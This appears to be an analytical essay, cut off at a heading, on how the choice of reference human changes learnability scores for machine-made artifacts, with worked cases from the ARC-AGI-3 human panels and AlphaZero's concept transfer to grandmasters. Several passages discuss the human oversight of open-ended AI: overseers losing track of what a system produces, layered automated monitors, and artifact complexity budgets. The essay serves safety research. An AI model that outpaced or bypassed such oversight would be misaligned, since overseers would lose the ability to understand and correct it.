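# Choosing the reference human when scoring machine-made artifacts for learnability

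## What a learnability score measures and where the observer enters

A learnability score measures how much an observer can learn from what a machine produces. Interest in such scores comes from AI systems that keep producing new material, such as a Go program that finds strategies nobody taught it, a prover that writes its own proofs, or a generator that builds practice environments for other AI systems. Anyone who wants to use this material, or to keep control of the system that produced it, must be able to learn from it, so some researchers have proposed making learnability a requirement for such systems.

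"People can learn from this" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people. The same strategy or lesson may help a professional but not a beginner, or the reverse. An artifact is anything a system produces that a person might learn from, such as a game strategy, a proof, an explanation or an environment. The observer is the person, group or model whose predictions or test results decide whether an artifact counts as learnable. A reference observer is one that the scorers fix in advance as their standard.

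### Novelty, learnability and the loss

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. A system is open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts, taken in order, keep surprising the observer (novelty) and also keep improving the observer's predictions of later ones (learnability).

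A system $S$ produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in order, and an observer $O$ watches them. After the first $t$ artifacts the observer has a predictive model, $\hat{X}_t$, which can make a guess about any later one. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the model formed after $t$ artifacts predicts artifact number $T$, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

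The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over any randomness in the system. In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$ and pick any later artifact $T$. Somewhere further on there is an artifact $T'$ that the frozen observer would predict even worse. Learnability holds the artifact still and varies the history:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

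An observer who has seen more artifacts ($t'$ of them instead of $t$) must predict artifact $T$ better than before.

A television showing random static illustrates why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing on the screen is less predictable than what came before, so the static is no longer novel. If someone switches the set at intervals to an arbitrary new channel of noise, the surprises continue, but earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

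As written, learnability is very strict, because the expected loss has to fall with every additional artifact. Hughes and colleagues offer a version they describe as weaker and more practical:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T)\ge \ell(t,T)\big)<\delta.$$

A longer history may now occasionally fail to help, as long as the probability of this is below a tolerance $\delta$. Calling this condition "weaker" is slightly loose, since neither condition implies the other. A loss that falls on average but fluctuates a lot meets the first condition and fails the second, while a loss that nearly always falls but very occasionally rises by a huge amount can meet the second and fail the first.

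In an invented example of the condition, two Go players study strategies from the same program and try to predict the fifth one. Each player's expected loss in predicting it depends on how many earlier strategies that player has seen.

| Earlier strategies seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's loss on the fifth | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Second player's loss on the fifth | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

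The first player's loss falls at every step, so the fifth strategy meets the condition for her. The second player improves with the second strategy and then stalls, so he fails the strict version, which allows no stalls. Suppose the exercise were repeated many times, and the first player's loss failed to fall between any two stages in at most 3% of runs. She would still pass with $\delta$ at 5%. If the second player stalls in every run, he fails under any useful choice of $\delta$.

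The loss function also determines what counts as worth learning. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and attends to the methods. They require the observer to fix the loss without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's artifacts, make up some that it finds novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. The same worry applies to picking the reference human after seeing which humans passed.

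### How the verdict moves with the observer

Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a "free parameter of great importance". They admit observers of any kind so that their definition can cover biological evolution and AI systems beyond human ability. They still give priority to human observers, partly because people want artifacts that are valuable to people, and partly for safety. An AI with a bigger memory than ours might continue to judge itself open-ended long after human observers could no longer follow what it produced.

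Memory matters because learnability assumes that the observer keeps what it has seen. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, he starts to forget older articles, and if he has forgotten what a derivative is, he will find an article on the chain rule harder, whatever else he has read since. Time also matters because every real observer has a horizon, written $\tau$, beyond which it stops watching, and a system can be open-ended only up to that horizon. Hughes and colleagues put the horizon for AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, at about one month of training, after which novelty levels off.

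They illustrate the dependence on the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles, while a superintelligent alien would understand every design and find none surprising. The system is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them.

Go is a more realistic example. The strategies of the Go program AlphaZero become novel to an average player earlier in its training than they do to an expert, and at some point they stop being learnable for the average player, who cannot work out how to use such unusual play. An oracle that already knew the optimal strategy would never find anything new in AlphaZero. Read literally, the learnability formula would not count AlphaZero as learnable for the oracle either, because it requires the observer's loss to fall, and the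 oracle's loss is already at its minimum even though it understands the play perfectly.

So, up to a point, a stronger observer can judge more artifacts learnable and fewer novel. Suppose an artifact counts as novel if the observer's loss before studying it is at least 4, and as learnable if study cuts the loss by at least 2. The figures below, again invented, give the loss before and after study.

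| Artifact | Novice | Expert | Near-oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| B | 8 → 8 | 5 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 9 → 9 | 6 → 3 | 1 → 0 |
| D | 9 → 9 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| E | 10 → 10 | 9 → 9 | 5 → 2 |
| Novel | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Learnable | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Switching from the novice to the expert triples the number of learnable artifacts and reduces the number of novel ones by one. Switching from the expert to the near-oracle loses most of both. "Stronger" combines skill at learning, which makes harder artifacts learnable, with existing knowledge, which removes the surprises and eventually the room for improvement. No artifact passes for both the novice and the expert. Only the novice learns from artifact A, so a scorer who used the expert alone would discard it.

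Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would eventually agree. They would if a reasonable observer is one whose predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. I doubt this makes the choice of reference human matter less, because people run out of time well before they would reach agreement.

 

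Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a more principled reason for doubt. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that the same object can look random or structured depending on those limits. In an extreme case, a short program generates pseudorandom numbers that no observer with realistic computing power can tell from chance without the secret starting number. Observers with different resources can therefore disagree about what there is to learn even when both reason well.

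### From a sequence to a score for one artifact

The definition concerns an endless sequence and an observer whose predictions someone can check at every step, which is impossible to test with people. A practical score measures the learning gain from one artifact or a small batch. This gain is the observer's test performance after studying the material minus their performance before, or minus that of a comparison group that did not study it. A pass rule turns the results into a verdict, for example "at least two testers succeed" or "the average gain exceeds ten points". These two rules can disagree about the same results. If two gifted testers succeed but the rest of the group learns nothing, the artifact passes the first rule and can fail the second.

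Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, developed a score of this kind for single images, with a small neural network as the observer. The network, already trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, reconstructs a new image with error $L_0$. A few training steps on that image alone bring the error to $L_T$, and the drop, $L_0 - L_T$, is the learning gain. The raw drop was too high for very noisy images, because their large initial error left more room for improvement. Ren therefore multiplied it by two factors, one favouring a moderate initial error and one favouring a low final error. With these factors, Korean and Greek characters scored higher than noise-blended digits that were initially just as unfamiliar, and pure noise scored close to zero.

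Ren also tried dividing the drop by the initial error, which gives $(L_0 - L_T)/L_0$, and the ranking turned upside down: familiar images now beat structured new ones. Education researchers have run into the same formula from the other side. Physics teachers commonly report the normalized gain,

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100\% - \text{pre}},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved. If the error is whatever separates a score from 100%, this is exactly Ren's ratio. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined test scores from 4,551 students on 89 courses and found that $g$ favours groups with high scores before teaching. They compared it with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores instead, and the two measures led to different conclusions about who had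 learned.

Suppose a novice's score rises from 20% to 40% and an expert's from 80% to 95%. The novice gains more in percentage points, 20 against 15, but the expert has the higher normalized gain, 0.75 against 0.25. So even a scorer who chose the reference observer carefully can introduce a preference for experts by using normalized gain.

What the test should measure is a separate question. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent can get better at anything. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If the payoffs are exact real numbers, trying one option once yields infinite information in the technical sense. Yet identifying the best of ten options never takes more information than specifying one out of ten. Their replacement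 measure counts only the information needed to reach a given level of reward.

Their argument concerns artificial agents, but the gap exists for people too. Someone might learn to predict a program's next move from its habits without playing any better. This is a reason to test performance as well as prediction. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the strongest test of an AI's discovery is whether scientists it has taught can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were previously beyond them.

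### Candidate observers and the settings around them

The reference observer can be a novice in the field, an expert such as the grandmasters who studied chess ideas from AlphaZero, the average of a population, or a person helped by AI. A population average gives one figure for people who may differ widely. For a person helped by AI, scorers must also choose between an assisted test, where the person may use the tool, and an unaided test, where they may not, even if it helped them study. Scorers can also combine several observers, using various rules.

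Specifying a reference observer takes more than naming the kind of person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller specification, though it was written for comparing AI systems with people. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI. This sample could serve unchanged as the reference observer for everyday explanations, but nearly all research mathematics would score as unlearnable if it were used there.

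A learnability test needs to fix the reference human's prior knowledge, time, memory, tools and motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires reports with a human baseline to state at least how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, reports must also briefly describe how the testers motivated participants and how much time people spent on a typical question. The reasoning is that poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline. In a learnability test, poor motivation would make artifacts look harder to learn from than they are.

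The effect of motivation seems to vary a lot. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without a chatbot, paying for correct answers was associated with higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 combinations of mathematics dataset, model and answer type, but the improvement was small. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* cites research on PISA, the international school assessment, in which motivation explained between 1% and 29% of the variation in mathematics results. At the upper end of that range, an artifact could easily score as unlearnable because the participants were bored.

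Human tests are slow, and an open-ended system may produce thousands of artifacts. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a proxy observer, a model inside the system that steers it towards artifacts the real observer would find novel and learnable. Ren's network does this for an image generator. It is much less clear whether a language model can do it for a particular kind of human, and novices seem the hardest to model.

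In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied language models that played primary-school pupils for trainee and practising teachers. Each simulated pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it held. In 130 conversations where human raters had found departures from the profile, the most common kind was knowledge the pupil should not have had, which made up 37% to 67% of departures, depending on the lesson. When the researchers replayed such moments from a subtraction lesson to the original model, it broke its profile again 62% of the time when given an isolated question and 70% to 90% of the time when the conversation was included. Because the researchers chose conversations that already contained a departure, these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs overall.

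The direction of the error matters for scoring because a proxy novice that knows too much will pass artifacts that leave real novices lost, and will see too little novelty in artifacts that would surprise them. Its mistakes may also be misleading. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simulated errors can be superficial departures from expert reasoning, with no stable misconception behind them, unless the designer specifies what the simulated learner can and cannot access.

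### Why overseers need to learn

Usefulness is one reason to want learnable artifacts. Hughes and colleagues give another, which is that people who oversee an open-ended system need at least a partial understanding of what its new artifacts mean. As the artifacts grow more complex, overseers lose the ability to give informed direction. The system may then be unsafe, and by the definition it is also no longer open-ended for humans, because they can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such a system should be able to help its human observers keep up, either through tools that explain its behaviour or by being designed to teach.

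*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an agent's output can still satisfy an oversight procedure that only requires them to approve or reject it. A learnability score would at least show that the person approving the output had learned nothing.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, adopt the Hughes definition and tie risk directly to the observer. They write the estimated risk of a future artifact $A$ as

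$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm it would do and $M_t$ is the observer's predictive state after $t$ artifacts. An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate stays under a threshold. Two observers with different predictive states can therefore reach different safety verdicts on the same artifact, and an observer who has stopped learning goes on judging new artifacts with an old model.

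Sheth and colleagues accept that human oversight is limited by the volume of artifacts and the difficulty of evaluating complex ones. They suggest layers of automated monitors that pass worrying cases upwards. They also propose "artifact complexity budgets", explicit limits on how fast or how far successive artifacts may change, so that the people evaluating the system can keep up. They leave open how to set the limit, which would depend heavily on the observer. In the invented table above, a budget that kept every artifact learnable for the novice would stop the system after A, while one set for the expert would let it continue to D.

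Neither paper specifies which humans it means. Hughes and colleagues refer to individual humans and society, while Sheth and colleagues refer to humans or simply the observer. Policy documents have begun to name audiences without ranking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an AI agent's decision-making to be made understandable to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. An engineer who runs the agent every day and a stranger whose loan application it has refused would need very different explanations, and one could easily fail a test that the other passes.

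## Untrained members of the public: the ARC-AGI-3 human tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games, called environments. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the games on members of the public, then released them in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to act and watch what changes to learn what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

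People designed these environments in a game studio that the Foundation set up for the purpose, so they are not the output of an open-ended AI system. The case is still relevant because the Foundation chose which environments to keep based on the measured results of a human panel. The environments are the artifacts, the panel is the reference observer, and an environment passes or fails based on how many people finished it.

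The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the game designers could rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They could not use numbers, letters or cultural conventions, such as green for "go", and had to avoid resemblances to existing games. These restrictions narrow the usual gap between novices and experts, because there is no subject to be expert in. They probably don't close it, since someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games is likely to guess the rules sooner.

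Finishing an environment is also decent evidence of learning. The developers let a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, and no level after the tutorial could be beaten this way. It is harder to establish what the player understood, because ARC Prize's public replays record every action but not the reasoning behind it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore collects spoken reports from people while they play.

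### Who the testers were and what they decided

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes in-person tests in San Francisco with 458 participants of various ages, incomes and levels of education. (The technical report gives the number as 486.) Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each environment solved. Participants had one attempt at each environment, though they could restart the level they were on. They got through about nine environments per session, and most of the public environments had between 10 and 15 testers.

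The ARC Prize Foundation decided against using online players as the standard, although they were far cheaper and more numerous. It had collected data from people who logged in to play during a preview in 2025, but explained that some of them might have played anonymously before, so their first recorded run might not have been their first. This would have been a serious flaw, because the test depends on players having no experience of the game.

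An environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two testers, working independently, completed every level. An environment that failed went back to its developer. The team looked at the share of testers who completed each level and where people dropped out, and watched replays to see what had confused them. The developer then revised the environment, or the Foundation left it out. Testers tried 414 candidate environments.

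The panel shaped the environments as well as filtering them, because developers fixed the places where its members got stuck. A panel of engineers would presumably have got stuck in fewer places, which would have left the benchmark harder for everyone else.

The panel was not the kind of representative sample that Burnell and colleagues proposed for comparing AI with people. ARC Prize did not control for demographics, and every participant was free and willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre for the money. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, has said that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or under-employed. Such a panel is unusual in AI research, but its members were not obviously more able than average.

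Motivation also affected the results. With a fixed session and a bonus for each solve, participants could earn more by abandoning a hard environment for an easier one. Some cycled rapidly through the environments this way, and the Foundation excluded their sessions from its analysis. Even in the remaining sessions, people seem to have given up fairly early. Testers were asked to wrap up only after 20 minutes, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones. Participants might well have solved more environments if they had been more patient, or if the bonus had rewarded patience.

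### What other pass rules would have kept

ARC Prize published a table of the number of plays and solves for each of the 25 public environments. The percentages and pass counts below were calculated from that table, and ARC Prize does not report them itself. Testers solved the environment in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

| Pass rule | Public environments that pass |
|---|---|
| At least two testers solve it | 25 |
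| At least three testers solve it | 23 |
| At least a third of testers solve it | 19 |
| At least half solve it | 10 |
| More than half solve it | 6 |
| At least three quarters solve it | 1 |

The result in the first row was almost guaranteed, because an environment needed two solvers to be included. The other rows show how much the size of the set depends on that requirement. With the same testers, requiring half the panel instead of two people would have cut the set from 25 environments to 10. Requiring three quarters would have left only r11l, which all ten of its testers solved.

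The public environments are a demonstration set, and the technical report describes the 110 private ones as significantly harder for both humans and AI. The private set would probably do worse under every rule except the first.

All of these rules treat a tester who completes eight of nine levels the same as one who completes none. The published table also gives the number of levels that the ten best players of each environment completed, so the rules leave out a lot of information about partial progress.

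| Environment | Testers | Solved every level | Completed at least two thirds of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | at least 10 |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | at least 10 |

At least ten of the 14 people who tried the environment bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels, so most of them had clearly learned how it worked. Most testers of sp80 never got that far. The two environments still look equally obscure under the inclusion rule, because each had two solvers. In lf52, eight of 11 testers completed at least nine of the ten levels, and four of them missed the last one.

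If the aim is to find environments that people can learn from, bp35 is a success, but a majority rule based on full solves would reject it. A rule requiring half the testers to complete two thirds of the levels would keep bp35 and reject sp80. The Foundation instead aimed to show that people can solve the environments completely, so counting only full solves makes sense.

### How much a panel of ten can establish

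At least half the testers succeeded in ten environments, but that count is fragile. In four of the ten, exactly half succeeded, so one more failure in each would reduce the count to six. If five of ten testers solve an environment, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who could solve it runs from 19% to 81%.

The rule of two solvers is lenient towards hard environments for the same reason. Suppose a share $p$ of people could solve an environment, and $n$ randomly chosen people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

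$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With ten testers, an environment that half of people can solve passes 99% of the time, and one that only a tenth can solve passes 26% of the time. A developer who revises and resubmits a failed environment gets another chance to pass, so some very hard environments could get in partly by luck.

The same formula shows that a rule requiring a fixed number of solvers, rather than a share of testers, gets easier to satisfy as more people take the test. One of the public environments, lp85, had 54 testers. With that many, an environment that only a tenth of people could solve would pass 98% of the time. This made no difference for lp85, which 15 people solved, but 15 out of 54 is only 28%, so lp85 would fail a rule that required a third of testers to solve it.

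Requiring a set share of the panel to succeed removes this oddity, but the result is still noisy. In panels of ten, an environment that 40% of people can solve would pass an "at least half" requirement about 37% of the time, and one that 60% can solve would fail about 17% of the time. A scorer who wants to know what most people can learn therefore needs larger panels. But even in a small panel, two independent solvers are good evidence that an untrained person can solve the environment at all, which is the Foundation's narrower question.

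### The second choice of observer: the scoring baseline

The panel decides which environments enter the benchmark, and a narrower group within it sets the standard for scoring AI systems. The score depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with people, where only moves in the game count and thinking between moves is free. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, in actions, and $a_l$ the number of actions the AI took. The level score is

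$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level it does not complete scores zero. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to AI actions is meant to penalize systems that try everything until something works. (The formula in the technical report caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.)

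The environment score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels and $k$ is the number completed. The first term stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others quickly. For example, in an environment with five levels, a player who completes four can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

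At launch, the baseline $h_l$ was the second-best tester on each level. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, this was meant to exclude the top performer as a possible outlier while keeping a competent human as the reference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the Foundation replaced the second-best tester with the median one and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%.

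In an invented example, five people complete a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions. The second-best player takes 30 and the median player takes 40. An AI completes the same level in 50.

| Player | Score against the second-best | Score against the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 50 actions | 36% | 64% |
| Fastest person, 20 actions | 100% (capped) | 115% (capped) |
| Median person, 40 actions | 56% | 100% |
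| Slowest person, 80 actions | 14% | 25% |

The AI's score on this level nearly doubles, although its play doesn't change. The median person, who had appeared mediocre, now scores as fully human-level.

ARC Prize changed the baseline because one set by a single very efficient run rewarded luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong choice could stop them from matching the lowest action count. ARC Prize raised the cap because a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%, since the good levels earned no extra credit to offset the bad one. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both humans and AI.

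The change had little effect on AI systems' scores because the leading models were then scoring below 1%, so a more generous baseline could raise their scores only slightly. The way ARC Prize defines the median may also have limited the effect. ARC Prize takes the median among the people who completed the level and, when their number is even, uses the slower of the two in the middle. With two or three completers, this is the second-best player, who was also the baseline before the change. In five of the 25 public environments, only two or three people completed the last level, which carries the most weight, so the baseline for that level stayed the same.

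The word "median" is therefore a little misleading, because the median solver of a hard level is a good deal better than the median tester. In sb26, five of 12 testers completed the final level. The baseline is now the third-fastest of those five, whereas before the reform it was the second-fastest.

### Whether "100% solvable by humans" describes a typical human

ARC Prize's main claim about ARC-AGI-3 is that it is "100% solvable by humans". Critics objected to this as soon as the benchmark came out, when it still used the second-best baseline. In a thread on the forum Hacker News, which lairv opened under the title *ARC-AGI-3*, one user passed on a list of complaints from an account called scaling01. The 100% meant only that some people had solved each environment, while AI systems were up against a much stricter standard. If a typical person solves 60% of the material and needs one and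 a half times as many actions as the second-best player, that person's score is

$$0.6\times\left(\frac{1}{1.5}\right)^2\approx 27\%.$$

The inputs were guesses, and the change to the median has since made the second one too harsh. A better question, from a commenter in the same thread, is what an "AI" would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen tester in each environment.

The published table allows a partial answer. Five of the public environments (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33) had exactly ten testers, so for these the table covers every tester. If each tester had matched or beaten the baseline's efficiency on every level they completed, their score would equal the limit set by those levels. Averaged over the ten testers, those limits are 74%, 46%, 44%, 100% and 71%. A randomly chosen tester would then score 67% on average across the five environments. The real figure must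 be lower, because about half of those who complete a level are less efficient than its median.

Chollet replied to critics in the thread that many AI benchmarks use people with doctorates as their human baseline, whereas ARC Prize had hired regular people. He said that each environment had ten testers, of whom between two and eight solved it, and usually five or more. He added that even the best human run was far from optimal, so the second-best was an achievable standard. Figures published later mostly support his claim about the number of solvers. Sixteen of the 25 public environments had at least five solvers, although several of those sixteen had more than ten testers.

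His reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the Foundation had picked gifted puzzle solvers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what 100% means. The Foundation words the claim more carefully in a longer statement, where it says that each environment was beaten by at least two people, and typically five or more, out of a "small uncontrolled panel" of about ten. That is accurate, and compatible with the average tester failing more often than not, as happened on the public set.

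The distinction matters more now that AI systems score at or near 100%. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 reached its score only with a special test setup. On the evidence of the public set, these systems perform well above the typical tester. A reader who took 100% to be an ordinary person's score would conclude that they had only just reached that person's level.

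### The same dispute over ARC-AGI-2

The previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, led to a similar argument. It consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept a task if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and typically nine or ten people tried each task. The leaderboard then listed a "human panel" score of 100%.

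A panel can score 100% in this sense even when every member scores well below that. Suppose three people try three tasks. The first person solves tasks 1 and 2, the second solves 2 and 3, and the third solves 1 and 3. Each task has two solvers, so the panel scores 100%, but each person scores 67%.

The real gap was similar in size. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmarks. The survey wrongly attributes the 100% to "expert panels", when the testers were untrained members of the public. The mistake is understandable, because a perfect score next to an average of 60% looks like the work of a separate, more skilled group.

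Critics also pointed out that the 98% the leaderboard had listed for humans on the first ARC-AGI benchmark was one person's score. Side by side, the two figures made the newer tasks look slightly easier for people, when they were considerably harder. ARC Prize has sometimes encouraged the looser reading itself. Its representative said in an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that "the average human can do these tasks". An average of 60% supports the weaker claim that the average person can do most of them.

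### Other reference humans for games

Other game benchmarks use different human references. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that play games from what they see on the screen, had to adopt a separate human reference for each benchmark it used. For GameWorld, two computer science graduate students each attempted all 170 tasks, and *VISTA* took the less experienced student as its reference for first-time play. For AI GameStore, 106 people recruited online played the games, and the reference for each game was the median score of everyone who had played it.

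With only two testers, ARC-AGI-3's rule that at least two testers solve each environment would have required both to solve it, so one tester's bad day could have removed an environment. The AI GameStore approach would have lowered the standard for AI systems. In 15 of the 25 public environments, fewer than half the testers finished, so the median player there did not complete the last level, and an AI could have matched the human reference without completing it either.

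## Elite experts: grandmasters learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people don't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They released a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

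The artifacts here are chess ideas, which Schut and colleagues call concepts, along with positions that illustrate them. The team first used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to test which concepts were teachable. Four of the world's best players then tried to learn some of the concepts that passed.

### How the concepts were found and filtered

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search that plays out possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%. AlphaZero learned whatever explains these disagreements late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

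For each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with inferior ones it had considered. At step $t$ of a continuation, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, $z_t^+$ for the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for a rejected one. A concept is a list of weights, $v$, that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

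Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes most weights to zero and removes irrelevant detail. In practice the inequality needs a positive margin, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise satisfy it. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities become puzzles for the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Many of the resulting vectors describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The teachability filter required a student that could play chess but had not learned the concept. They used the latest AlphaZero training checkpoint whose preferred move matched the finished program's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Fifty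 passes through a small set of the concept's positions brought the student to a level that ordinary self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach.

This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The novelty filter measures how well a concept can be built from patterns in human games, compared with patterns in AlphaZero's own. If $u_i^h$ are the main directions of network activity in grandmaster games and $u_i^a$ those in AlphaZero's games, the score using the first $k$ directions is

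$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error left over when using only human patterns, and the second is the error left over when using AlphaZero's patterns. A concept passed if the first error was larger for every $k$ tested. Because the human patterns come from grandmaster games, "novel" here means novel to grandmasters. An idea that grandmasters use routinely would fail even if no club player had heard of it.

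### What a different student would have let through

Nearly every concept was kept or rejected based on whether the student could learn it, so the student's strength matters. A weaker student would probably have caused both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. AlphaZero discovered piece values first, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refined it over hundreds of thousands of training steps, according to research quoted in The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts appeared around the same time as that burst. A student from before the burst would lack the ordinary ideas behind AlphaZero's advanced plans, and a handful of examples would be unlikely to make up for that. But it would learn a lot from puzzles about ordinary ideas, so those ideas would pass as teachable and the novelty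 filter would have to remove them.

A stronger student, such as one that already agreed with AlphaZero half the time, might have learned subtler plans that the chosen student missed. But it would also have known more of the concepts in advance, and some of those would have been excluded because it had nothing left to learn, perhaps including some that no grandmaster knew. Taking the latest checkpoint with under 20% agreement is a reasonable compromise because it selects the most capable player that still lacks the idea, though the 20% threshold is a judgment call.

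A more basic worry is that the student, at any strength, may not learn as people do. It is an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and already partway through the same training, so it could easily learn a concept that a person could not learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found some reason to expect this in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from AlphaZero's late layers, because in those layers its games seemed to contain more than human games did.

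The study partly tests how well the student works as a proxy observer. The grandmasters were shown only concepts that the student had learned, and they improved on 8 of the 13. Because they never saw the concepts that the student had failed to learn, the results can't show whether people could have understood some of those too.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

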